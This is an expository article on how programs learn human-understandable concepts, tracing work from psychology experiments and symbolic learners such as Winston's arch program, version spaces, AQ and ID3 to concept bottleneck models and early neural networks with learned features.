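# Learning human-understandable concepts from data, from symbolic AI to large language models

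## What a concept is and when a learned one is interpretable

Concept learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program works out a general category, such as "bird", "arch" or "past tense", from examples. A concept is human-understandable when a person can name it and apply it to new cases. Researchers want programs to use such concepts because someone who can read what a program has learned can check it, dispute it and sometimes correct it. The symbolic programs of the 1950s to 1980s made this possible with almost no extra work, because their output was a description in words or logic. Neural networks, which have dominated the field since the 2010s, learn internal features that nobody chose or named. Much research since then has tried to find named concepts inside such networks or to build them in from the start.

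### Cases and descriptions

In the textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, Mitchell (1997) treats a concept as a subset of a larger set, as birds are a subset of animals. Equivalently, the concept "bird" is a function that returns "true" for every bird and "false" for every other animal. Learning a concept means inferring its function from examples labelled as members or non-members.

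A set of cases alone is not much use to a person. Someone with a list of ten thousand birds still needs a description that picks out birds in order to recognize the next one. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of objects paired with a set of descriptions. The objects are all those that fit every description in the set, and the descriptions are all those, from an agreed stock, that are true of every object. For example, "red" paired with all red things is a concept. Adding "zero" to the description narrows the concept to red zeros.

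A small invented case shows what the definition rules out. Take four photographs of birds and a stock of four descriptions:

| Photograph | Red wings | Brown wings | Conical beak | Long beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no | yes |

Photographs A and B form the concept "red wings", and A and C form the concept "conical beak". A and D have no description in common, so nothing in this vocabulary separates them from B and C. A program could still learn to answer "true" for A and D and "false" for B and C, but the function it learned would have no name. Many features inside neural networks are roughly like this.

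The descriptions a program can use also limit what it can learn. In Mitchell's main example, the program has to learn on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport, given six attributes of each day, such as sky, wind and humidity. The attributes allow 96 different days, which have 2⁹⁶ subsets, about 8 × 10²⁸. If the program may only write descriptions that fix some attributes and leave the others open, like "sunny, strong wind, anything else", it can express 973 of those subsets. The descriptions of all 973 are easy to read, but the program cannot learn any other subset, however many examples it is given.

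### Definitions and prototypes

Descriptions of that kind assume one side of an old dispute about concepts. According to the classical theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* states it, a complex concept can be analyzed into conditions that every member must meet and that together are enough for membership. The standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) attributes the theory's appeal to how much one list of conditions can explain. On this theory, people acquire a concept by putting the conditions together and sort new cases by checking them one at a time, and the same conditions determine what the word refers to. Psychologists also based experiments on the theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a tradition, beginning with Jerome Bruner and colleagues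 in 1956, that used categories such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly people found the rule.

Good definitions are very hard to find. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and philosophers still have not agreed on a replacement despite dozens of papers. Ludwig Wittgenstein had already argued that an everyday word such as "game" has no defining conditions, and that games resemble one another as members of a family do. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) illustrates the idea with the items AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a letter with a neighbour, but no letter appears in all four.

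Rosch and Mervis also tested this. They took six broad categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 items in each, and had 400 students list the attributes of items, with a minute and a half for each. In four of the categories just one attribute held for all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Some of the shared attributes were useless as definitions, since "you eat it" is true of fruit but also of many other things. Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by how widely the rest of its category shared its attributes, and compared the scores with other people's ratings of how good an example the item was. The rank correlations ran from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. People may feel so sure that a common core exists because they think of typical vehicles, such as cars and trucks,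 and forget others on the list, such as the elevator.

The categories were very broad. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the exercise with pictures of narrower categories, such as chairs and cars, they found many more attributes common to all members. Typicality still followed shared attributes, but finding a definition looks less hopeless for "chair" than for "furniture".

Findings like these led to prototype theory, which holds that a thing belongs to a category if it has enough of the characteristic properties, none of which is required. This theory also has problems. Most people, including children, think a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Prototypes also combine poorly. People expect a pet fish to be brightly colored, though they don't expect this of pets or fish in general. Typicality is also weaker evidence against definitions than it first appears. According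 to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people rate some triangles as better triangles than others, even though "triangle" has an exact definition. So people can make graded judgments about a category with a sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the structure of concepts unsettled and mentions that concepts may have several kinds of structure for different purposes.

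Early machine learning mostly represented concepts as definitions. In the editorial *Machine Learning and Concept Formation*, Langley (1987) complained that most AI researchers described concepts as logical combinations of features, even though robins are more typical birds than penguins. Definitions are appealing because a program can check a list of conditions mechanically and a person can read it. But they can be hard to write. For example, "red wings and a conical beak" describes the male northern cardinal, a North American songbird, but the female is mostly brown with a tinge of red in the wings. The rule therefore needs either an exception or a threshold for how much red is enough.

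### What a neural network computes

A modern program that identifies the species of a bird from a photograph is usually a neural network. The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), so a picture 224 pixels square becomes a list of 150,528 numbers.

The network turns this list into another list, then another, until it reaches one number per species. Each step is a layer. Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit, which in the simplest design multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a rule such as "replace anything negative with zero". A layer's output list is the network's representation of the photograph at that stage.

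A representation of 500 numbers is a point in a space with 500 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of 500 numbers. A photograph's score measures how far it lies along the direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. With three dimensions, the representation (0.5, 2, 1) and the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6) give a score of 0 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. If photographs of red-winged birds reliably score high and other photographs score low, that direction is a concept direction for "red wings". A single unit corresponds to a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. The direction in this example combines the second and third units, so someone who inspected the units one at a time might never notice the concept.

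The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. For each batch of photographs, the training procedure calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It often repeats this for millions of steps.

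This is supervised learning, because someone has labelled every photograph with its species. Langley calls the labeller "a benevolent teacher". In unsupervised learning the photographs have no labels, so the loss has to be computed from the photographs themselves. For instance, the network might have to compress each photograph into a short list of numbers and rebuild the photograph from that list.

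Neither loss depends on whether a person could understand the network's intermediate values. Two networks can identify species equally well even if only one represents wing color along a clear direction. Training on species labels alone favors that representation only where it helps identify species.

### Two routes from pixels to species

The bird classifier can go straight from pixels to species, using whatever intermediate representations training produces. Alternatively, one part of the program can estimate two concepts, wing color and beak shape, from the photograph, and another part can predict the species using only those estimates. Researchers now call this second design a concept bottleneck model.

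With the direct route, it is hard to find out why the program gave its answer. A common technique highlights the pixels that mattered most. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate the limits of this technique with a picture of a red sports car that a program has tagged "positive". The highlighted pixels cover the car, but they do not show whether the program responded to it being a car, being red or being sporty, so nobody can use them to predict what the program would do with a red bus. Highlighted pixels on a cardinal's wing are ambiguous in the same way.

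The concept route gives an answer in words: red wings 0.9, conical beak 0.8, therefore cardinal. Barbiero and colleagues interpret each number as the probability that the object belongs to the concept. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, allow an intermediate value to express either uncertainty or partial presence. This ambiguity reflects the dispute over definitions and prototypes. A value of 0.5 for red wings could come from a blurred photograph of a male cardinal, whose wings are fully red but hard to see, or from a sharp photograph of a female, whose wings are easy to see but only slightly red.

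Classifying through concepts can also lose information. If the program uses only wing color and beak shape, no amount of training will let it distinguish two species that have the same of both, even when the photograph shows an obvious difference in the tail.

### Which concepts, and what ties them to the data

Somebody has to decide that wing color and beak shape are the concepts to use, and what each term covers. For "red wings", they must decide whether a red tinge counts and whether the term refers to the folded or the spread wing. Knab and colleagues call this concept semantics, and it produces a concept vocabulary with meanings that people can understand. The program then needs a way to tell from pixels whether a wing is red. They call this concept grounding, and it produces a learned mapping from photographs to concept values. They argue that earlier work had mostly left the distinction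 between semantics and grounding implicit.

A program can learn concepts from labelled or unlabelled data. A birdwatcher can write down the vocabulary, label some photographs with it and train a network to reproduce the labels. Or a program can look for recurring patterns in unlabelled photographs, and a person or a language model can name the patterns afterwards. Knab and colleagues describe the labelled approach as the usual one where people already know which concepts matter. Starting from patterns is more useful where they don't, and it may find something that no expert would have listed, but it may also find the equivalent of photographs A and D.

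Semantic faults and grounding faults need different repairs. A vocabulary that lacks tail length has a semantic fault, which better detection of wing color will not fix. In a grounding fault, the vocabulary is fine but a name is attached to the wrong thing. Suppose every red-winged bird in the training photographs was sitting at a red feeder, and no other bird was. A network could then learn to detect the feeder and call it "red wings". Its concept accuracy, the share of its concept predictions that match human labels, would still be perfect on new photographs from the same garden. Its task accuracy, the share of species it gets right, might also be excellent.

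### Interpretable to whom

Even a well-grounded concept helps only readers who understand it. Marconato and colleagues note that a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" (situated within the layer of cells that lines an organ) in the explanation of a diagnosis, but the word is gibberish to the patient. Similarly, most people recognize that an animal is a bird faster than they recognize its species, but experts do both equally easily. An expert might find "looks like a summer tanager" more informative than a list of wing and beak measurements. Even familiar words can mislead, because concept labels often come from existing datasets, whose creators may have meant something slightly different by "red" than the person reading the explanation. Marconato and colleagues therefore require that concepts with the same name have the same meaning for the machine and for the particular person, and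 they define this requirement formally.

Barbiero and colleagues propose testing whether a model is interpretable to a particular reader by comparing two answers to the same input. The first is the model's answer, translated into the reader's terms. The second is the answer the reader works out after the input is translated into those terms. The model is interpretable to that reader if the two answers agree for every possible input, and partly interpretable if they agree for only some. The degree of interpretability therefore depends on the reader, and a model can be highly interpretable to an ornithologist but barely interpretable to a child.

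Nobody could carry out the test on raw pixels, because even a ten-by-ten picture of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. With two yes-or-no concepts between the pixels and the species, there are only four combinations, and a birdwatcher can compare the program's answer for each with their own in a minute. This is much of the appeal of concepts. But checking the four combinations tests only the step from concepts to species. The check also needs what Barbiero and colleagues call a sound translation, in which the reader's word and the model's apply to the same objects. "Red" translates soundly into the Latin "rubrum" but not into "unum", because some red things are not the number one. The network that learned to detect the feeder would give the right answer for all four combinations, but its "red wings" concept would be wrong for a cardinal away from the feeder.

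## Concepts as symbolic descriptions, 1956 to 1990

Psychologists studied how people learn defined concepts before anyone programmed a computer to learn them, and the first concept-learning programs imitated the people in those experiments. For *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin used a deck of 81 cards. Each card showed one to three crosses, circles or squares in green, red or black, inside one to three borders. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red circles", and showed the participant one card that fit it. The participant then picked more cards and found out after each one whether it fit too.

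Some participants changed one attribute of the first card at a time, a strategy that Bruner and colleagues called conservative focusing. Suppose the first card has two red circles and one border. If a card with three red circles and one border also fits the rule, the number of figures doesn't matter. If a card with two green circles and one border doesn't fit, the color matters. When the rule joins its conditions with "and", there are 16 possible rules, because each of the four attributes either matters or doesn't. Each test halves that number, so four tests are enough. People had much more trouble with rules like "red or circular", and so did many later programs.

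Around 1960, the psychologist Earl Hunt began writing programs that modelled this behavior. Hunt, Marin and Stone published the best known of them, the Concept Learning System, in 1966. It sorted labelled examples into piles by one attribute, then sorted each pile by another, and stopped when every pile held only members or only non-members of the concept. The sorting questions form a decision tree, which a person can follow from the first question to an answer. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) says that Hunt's system looked several questions ahead and balanced the cost of measuring an attribute against the cost of a wrong answer. *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) mentions medical diagnosis as a use for this, since some tests cost far more than others.

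### Concepts written by hand

Most AI programs of the period used concepts that people had typed in, rather than learning their own. A semantic network stored concepts as nodes joined by labelled links, so that "canary" had an "is a" link to "bird", "bird" had a "has" link to "wings", and a program could follow the links to conclude that canaries have wings. A frame, which Marvin Minsky proposed in 1974, was like a form with blanks. The frame for "bird" might have a blank for how the animal moves, with "flies" already filled in as a default, and the frame for "penguin" could overwrite it. Expert systems mostly used if-then rules. MYCIN, a 1970s program for choosing antibiotics, had hundreds of rules that linked findings such as the shape of a bacterium to a probable identity. Stefik and colleagues (1982) explain that people called such systems "knowledge based" because their performance depended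 heavily on facts and rules of thumb taken from experts.

Getting rules from experts was slow. Quinlan puts the usual rate at a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. Experts were also better at judging cases than at explaining their judgments. If a program could work out the rules from judged cases, experts would only have to supply those cases. This became the main practical argument for concept learning.

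### Winston's arches

An arch can be any color or size, but its blocks have to stand in the right relations to one another, which a list of attributes for the whole scene cannot express. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), addressed such concepts with a program that learned from scenes of toy blocks.

*Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) describes the arch lesson scene by scene. The program turned each scene into a network with a node for each block and labelled arrows for the relations between blocks, such as "supports" or "touches". Winston had programmed it to detect these relations. When a person labelled the first scene "arch", the program stored the scene's network under that name. It compared each later scene with the stored network, described the difference, and revised the stored network to account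 for the new scene's label.

| Scene | Label | Main difference | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brick lies across two upright bricks | arch | none | Store the network |
| The two uprights touch | not an arch | contact between the uprights | The uprights must not touch |
| The uprights do not hold up the top brick | not an arch | no support | The uprights must support the top |
| A wedge lies across the uprights | arch | shape of the top | The top may be any prism |

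The last revision is a generalization. Winston had the program look for the smallest category already in its memory that contained both the brick and the wedge, which was "prism". Another way to generalize would have been to invent the category "brick or wedge", which would fit the examples but cover no other shapes. If the fourth scene had shown a pyramid on top, the smallest existing category would have been "object", and anything could then have sat on the uprights.

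After four scenes, the program had a description of an arch that anyone can read: two upright blocks that do not touch hold up a prism. Minsky and Papert concede that the description falls short of an adult's idea of an arch because it leaves out the passage or hole.

The two scenes labelled "not an arch" are near misses, meaning that each differs from an arch in only one respect. If the uprights had touched and the top brick had also been lying on the floor, the program could not have determined which fault disqualified the scene. Porter calls the method teacher-dependent for this reason. The teacher had to know the program's current description and choose the next scene accordingly, and the program did not check its revised description against earlier scenes. Minsky and Papert acknowledge that scenes in the wrong order could cause errors from which the program could not recover. The program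 therefore does not seem to deserve all the credit for discovering that contact and support matter, since the teacher already knew what an arch was and picked the scenes that isolated those two relations.

The program could use a learned concept for more than recognition. Once it had learned "arch", it could describe a scene of nine blocks in terms of arches instead of listing every relation among the nine blocks. Minsky and Papert contrasted this with programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights. They argued that each weight depends so much on the others that it has no meaning on its own, which leaves the rest of a program with little to build on.

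### Keeping every description that fits

Winston's program kept one description at a time and could commit to it too early. In 1977 Young, Plotkin and Linz proposed keeping two descriptions, an upper and a lower bound. The University of Edinburgh's *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (1981) shows how this works for contact between blocks. Two blocks are either separate or touching, and touching blocks either "marry" or "abut". If all the arches so far have had blocks that marry, the lower bound is "marry". If no near miss has ruled anything out, the upper bound is "any relation". When a new scene falls between the bounds, its label moves one bound toward the other. The program has learned the concept once the bounds meet.

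Tom Mitchell developed a general form of this idea in the late 1970s. The version space is the set of all descriptions that agree with every example so far. Mitchell's method stores only its most specific and most general members, because everything else in the set lies between them.

Suppose objects can be red or blue, square or circular, and small or large. A description gives each attribute either a specific value or "any", which leaves it open.

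| Example | Member? | Most specific description | Most general description | Descriptions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, square, small | yes | red, square, small | any, any, any | 8 |
| blue, square, small | no | red, square, small | red, any, any | 4 |
| red, circle, small | yes | red, any, small | red, any, any | 2 |

The second example differs from the first only in color, so the concept must require red. The third differs from the first only in shape, so shape cannot matter. The concept could still be either "small red things" or "red things", and one large red object is enough to decide between them. If the object is a member, the specific description widens to "red, any, any". If it isn't, the general description narrows to "red, any, small".

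Even before that, both remaining descriptions include every small red object and exclude every blue one, so a program can classify those with certainty and report that large red ones are still undecided. It can also work out which example would be most informative, much as Bruner's participants did when they changed one attribute at a time. The order of the examples doesn't matter in the way it did for Winston's program.

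Mitchell and colleagues used version spaces in LEX, a program that learned when to apply each technique for solving integrals. Its categories formed trees, with sine and cosine under "trigonometric" and "trigonometric" under "transcendental", so it could generalize from sin *x* and cos *x* to all trigonometric functions. LEX did much of its training without a teacher by proposing practice problems, solving them, and treating each step on the solution path as a positive example and each step off it as a negative one.

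### Rules and trees

Version spaces work well when descriptions use only "and". Ryszard Michalski's AQ algorithm (1969) could also learn rules with "or". It picks one member of the concept as a seed and searches for conjunctions (conditions joined by "and") that are true of the seed and false of every non-member. It keeps the conjunction that scores best on a criterion set by the user, such as covering the most members or using the fewest conditions. It then sets aside the members covered by that conjunction, picks a new seed from the rest, and repeats until all members are covered. The final rule joins the chosen conjunctions with "or".

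None of the descriptions in the previous section picked out just bird photographs A and D. AQ, which allows "or", would return "red wings and a conical beak, or brown wings and a long beak". This is correct and easy to read, but it isn't obvious that it describes a concept rather than two birds. A language with "or" can express any set of cases that its attributes can tell apart, if necessary by listing them one by one.

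Quinlan's ID3 program, a descendant of Hunt's system, builds decision trees. It grew out of a challenge from Donald Michie, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, to predict from features of a chess position whether one side would lose within a fixed number of moves. Hunt's look-ahead needed a lot of computation. ID3 instead chooses whichever attribute most reduces uncertainty about the answer. For a group with *p* members and *n* non-members, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

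I(p, n) = −[p/(p+n)] log₂[p/(p+n)] − [n/(p+n)] log₂[n/(p+n)].

This is 1 bit when members and non-members are equally common and 0 when the group contains only one kind. Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unspecified activity and five unsuitable, which gives an entropy of 0.940 bits. Splitting them by outlook produces three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Entropy |
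|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The average, weighted by group size, is (5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694. Testing the outlook therefore gains about 0.246 bits, compared with 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. ID3 tests the outlook first and then treats each group as a new problem. The finished tree tests humidity on sunny mornings and wind on rainy ones, and doesn't use temperature at all. A morning is suitable if it is overcast, sunny with normal humidity, or rainy without wind.

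ID3 is fast, but it can miss a simpler tree because it never revises a choice. For large problems, it builds a tree from a random subset of the examples, adds some of the examples that the tree misclassified to the subset, and builds a new tree. Quinlan reports that this method produced correct trees after a few rounds for up to 30,000 examples with as many as 50 attributes. One company told a journal that a commercial descendant of ID3 had raised the company's revenue by more than ten million dollars a year.

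Quinlan preferred simple trees because they were more likely to classify new cases correctly. Readability was largely a by-product, and some correct trees for chess endgames were too large for chess players to understand. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, addressed this problem by having an expert divide a chess problem into named subproblems and then inducing a small tree for each. The result was readable, but the expert had supplied the intermediate concepts.

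### New categories and new terms

In all these methods, a person had already chosen the category the program should learn. Conceptual clustering, which Michalski and Robert Stepp developed in the early 1980s, looks for groups of unlabelled cases that have good descriptions. Ordinary clustering groups cases that are close by some numerical measure, and a person has to work out afterwards what the members have in common. Given the four birds, a conceptual clustering program could divide them by wing color or by beak shape, but it would have no basis for grouping A with D. Douglas Fisher's COBWEB (1987) did not require exact definitions. It stored the probability of each attribute value in each group and favored groupings that made their members' attributes easier to predict. A bird could then belong to a group without having every typical feature, which is closer to prototype theory than to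 the classical theory.

In inductive logic programming, a program learns logical rules about relations from examples and background facts. Predicate invention lets it add relations that are missing from its vocabulary. Suppose the program has to define "great-grandparent" using only "mother" and "father". It needs eight rules, because each of the three steps up the family tree can go through a mother or a father. If it first invents a relation that holds when someone is a mother or a father, it needs two rules for the new relation and one for "great-grandparent". The new relation is the concept "parent", but the program can only label it with an arbitrary symbol such as *p1*. Cigol, a program that Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine presented in 1988, prompted its user to name the relations it invented.

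### Soybeans and tumors

At the University of Illinois, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared two ways of getting rules for an expert system that diagnosed soybean diseases. One set of rules came directly from experts. An AQ-family program induced the other from diagnosed cases, which described features such as the weather, the time of year and the state of the leaves. The induced rules gave better diagnoses than the experts' rules.

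The program learned from cases that people had diagnosed, so the comparison tested it against experts' ability to write their diagnostic skill down as rules, not against the skill itself. This was the comparison that mattered to builders of expert systems, and soybean diagnosis became a standard test for learning programs. But later accuracy figures are not always comparable with the original ones. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), an email between researchers who used the data, describes differences between the 1980 paper and the files in public circulation.

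A later member of the family, AQ15, produced a more surprising result. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) tested the program on patient records from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. The records covered 148 patients in lymphography (X-ray examination of the lymphatic system), 286 who had had breast cancer operations, and 339 with tumors that had started in one of 22 places in the body. The program learned from a random 70% of each set and classified the rest, and the researchers averaged the results over four such splits. For each diagnosis, they then kept only the conjunction that covered the most patients.

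| Task | Rules kept | Conjunctions | Single conditions | Accuracy | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphography | all | 12 | 37 | 81% | 85% (estimate) |
| | largest only | 4 | 10 | 82% | |
| Breast cancer recurrence | all | 41 | 160 | 66% | 64% |
| | largest only | 2 | 7 | 68% | |
| Site of primary tumor | all | 104 | 551 | 39% | 42% |
| | largest only | 20 | 112 | 29% | |

In lymphography, removing two-thirds of the conjunctions did not reduce accuracy. The rise from 81% to 82% is not meaningful, since each test set had only about 44 patients and a single patient changes accuracy by more than two percentage points. The same kind of cut lowered accuracy by ten points in the tumor task. A milder cut, which removed only conjunctions that uniquely covered a single patient, left 42 of the 104 and raised accuracy to 41%. Michalski and colleagues attribute the difference between the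 tasks to the data. A conjunction covered eight patients on average in lymphography, which suggests strong patterns, but only 2.3 in the tumor task, where the rules came close to listing individual patients.

In the version of the breast cancer dataset that later became public, 201 of the 286 patients had no recurrence. Always predicting "no recurrence" is therefore right about 70% of the time, which is more accurate than both the rules and the specialists. The two surviving conjunctions were very easy to read, but they probably captured little about the disease.

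With the shortened rules, many patients no longer fit any conjunction exactly, so AQ15 gives them the diagnosis whose conjunction fits best. A condition that the patient meets counts as 1. One that the patient fails counts as the fraction of possible values that the condition allows, for example 0.5 if it allows two values out of four. To score the fit, the program multiplies these numbers by each other and by the share of training patients that the conjunction covered. Michalski and colleagues acknowledge that part of a concept's meaning is therefore in the written rule and part is in the method of matching. They compare the conjunction that covers the most cases to a prototype, and those that cover few cases to exceptions or errors. But a doctor who applied the four lymphography rules literally would not always reach the program's answer. By the test of interpretability in the previous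 section, which compares the reader's answer with the model's, the shorter rules could be less interpretable than the long ones.

### Testing comprehensibility on people

Michalski's comprehensibility postulate of 1983 requires a program's results to be symbolic descriptions, similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same cases. Each part should make sense as a single piece of information and translate directly into ordinary language. This is a reasonable aim, but the postulate doesn't include a way to check whether a program has met it. The AQ15 paper calls its rules easy to comprehend but reports no test of this on doctors. It treats accuracy on new cases as the most important criterion, and much of machine learning later used accuracy alone.

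Michie proposed three standards in 1988 that made comprehension part of the definition of learning:

- A program meets the weak criterion if it predicts better as it gets more data.
- To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbolic form.
- To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach what it has learned to people, who must then do better than they would have done by studying the data alone.

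AQ, ID3 and Winston's program all produced symbolic output. Nobody seems to have tested the ultra-strong criterion until Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues ran trials, published in 2018. They measured comprehensibility by letting people study a rule briefly and counting how many new cases those people could then classify correctly with it.

The main trial involved 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who knew some logic and some Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. They worked on an invented chemistry problem, which was the grandparent relation with codes in place of the people and family terms. Twenty-two first tried to find the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got it right. The other 21 in this group then averaged 1.76 correct answers on seven questions about new cases. After they read the four rules that a program called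 Metagol had induced, their average on a matching set of questions rose to 5.24. The 21 students outside this group saw the rules without first trying to find them, and averaged 4.33.

The second group matters because the first might have improved just through practice. The second group's score of 4.33 is far above 1.76, so the rules themselves evidently helped. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the students without the rules did worse than they would have by guessing, perhaps because many gave no answer. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, and guessing on all five would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

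Every student in the trial already had the concept "grandparent", so it is also strange to call it a concept that people cannot learn. They could not find it behind the codes, and the trial does not show that they recognized it once they had the rules. They may have applied the four rules mechanically. That would still meet Michie's criterion, which requires only better performance, but it would be a modest kind of understanding.

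An earlier experiment by the same team, with 78 students, gives a better idea of what makes a rule comprehensible. The students read short Prolog programs for four family relations and understood them better with ordinary words such as "mother" than with codes. Students who could say what a program defined answered more questions about it correctly, although asking them to name it before they answered made no difference. Adding the invented relation "parent" did not help in general. Its benefit came close to significance only for great-grandparent, the longest program, and only when students saw codes and did not have to name the program first.

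The "ancestor" program was the hardest, even though its text was short. It is recursive, defining an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly. Counting conditions, as the AQ15 study did, is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people understand the program.

### What the programs needed from people

Porter compared four of these programs in 1983, including INDUCE, another of Michalski's. Its language had the full expressive power of first-order logic, which can describe objects and their relations and make statements about "all" or "some" objects.

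| Program | What its descriptions can express | How it gets examples | Effect of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston's | Relations between parts, with little use of "or" | One at a time from a careful teacher | Severe |
| ID3 | Attributes joined by "and" and "or", but no relations | All at once | Manageable if the tree may make some errors |
| INDUCE | Relations, "and", "or", exceptions | All at once | Probably confined to a few removable conjunctions |
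| LEX | Attributes and categories joined by "and" | One at a time, partly from its own practice | Severe without extra bookkeeping |

Wrong labels are a particular problem for methods that require a description to agree with every example. Suppose the concept in the version-space example is "red things", and someone marks the small red circle as a non-member by mistake. The only descriptions left are "red, square, small" and "red, square, any". The next red circle with a correct label contradicts both, which leaves the version space empty. Mitchell's remedy was to keep additional pairs of bounds that could disagree with one example, two examples and so on, which required more storage. AQ15 and the later tree-building programs allowed some disagreement by deleting small conjunctions or cutting branches off trees. This often improved accuracy on new cases, but it could not distinguish a labeling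 error from a correctly labeled rare case, such as a rare disease.

A richer description language made a program's search harder. INDUCE could express far more than ID3, but it had so many possible descriptions to search that it relied on rules of thumb from its users to discard most of them. ID3 was fast partly because its language was so limited. It could not have learned "arch" from descriptions of each block, even with more examples, because its trees could not express that one block supports another. Quinlan calls attributes "inadequate" when two cases match on every attribute but have different labels. According to Michalski and colleagues, the breast cancer and tumor records had this fault.

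Some programs could extend their vocabulary. AQ15 could define new attributes by combining old ones, but it used background rules that a person had written. Predicate invention went further, but it also built new terms from existing ones and could not supply an attribute that nobody had recorded.

People gave the existing terms their meaning. Doctors in Ljubljana had examined the patients before AQ15 received a list of attributes for each one, with 18 attributes for lymphography, nine for breast cancer and 17 for primary tumors. Winston's program did more of the describing itself, but only for scenes of simple blocks and with relations that Winston had programmed in. For anything like a photograph of a bird, somebody had to look at the picture and type "red wings". These learning programs did not address how to connect such words to raw data, which later became known as the symbol grounding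 problem.

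## Neural networks that learned their own features, 1986 to 2000

Early neural networks, like the symbolic programs, depended on features that people supplied. In the perceptrons of the 1960s, designers fixed the connections into the intermediate units by hand, and training adjusted only the connections from those units to the output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described how to train the intermediate units too. They called these units "hidden" because the training examples specify the network's inputs and outputs but not the values of these units.

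Backpropagation works out how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the right answer is 1. If the error is half the squared difference, the error changes at a rate of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 as the output rises. Each unit converts its total input to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, whose slope is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24 where the output is 0.6. The error therefore changes at a rate of −0.4 × 0.24 = −0.096 as the unit's total input rises. If a hidden unit feeds this output unit through a weight of 2, the rate for the hidden unit's own value is −0.096 × 2 = −0.192. The negative sign means that a higher value would have reduced the error. If a hidden unit feeds several output units, backpropagation adds the rates it gets through each of them, then repeats the calculation for the previous layer.

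Training uses these rates to adjust the weights, so a hidden unit comes to respond to whatever helps reduce the error, which a person can sometimes identify. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. In each hidden unit, mirror-image positions ended up with equal and opposite weights, so if a row was symmetrical, its weighted inputs summed to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row summed to zero.

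### Two family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) looked for features that correspond to familiar concepts. The data came from two invented family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as "Colin, mother, Victoria". The two trees yielded 104 facts, using 12 relationships such as "father" and "niece".

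The network received the first person and the relationship and had to produce the second person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't show that two people were both old or both Italian. The 24 person units fed a layer of only six units, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of 12, which fed a layer of six and then an output layer with one unit per person.

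After training the network on 100 of the facts, Hinton inspected the weights into the six units that encoded the first person. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The facts did not include any of these properties, but all three help to predict the answer. For instance, a person's mother is one generation above them, and their husband is in the same generation. Most of the other units did not distinguish between nationalities, so English people had nearly the same codes as their Italian counterparts, and what the network learned about one family also applied to the other.

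None of the six units tracked sex, which most people would probably mention when describing a relative. The first person's sex adds nothing because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since a mother is always female. Hinton expected the first person's sex to be more useful if the network had also learned a relationship such as "spouse". The learned features depended on the questions the network had to answer, so they could easily differ from the concepts a person would consider important.

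To make the weights readable, Hinton also shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. Without this shrinkage, the network reached negligible error after 573 passes through the facts. The readable weights came from a run of 1,500 passes with shrinkage. But shrinkage also sometimes spread a feature over two units, each with weights half the usual size. It favors this because the penalty depends on squared weights, and two half-size weights have a total penalty of (½*w*)² + (½*w*)² = ½*w*², compared with *w*² for one full-size weight.

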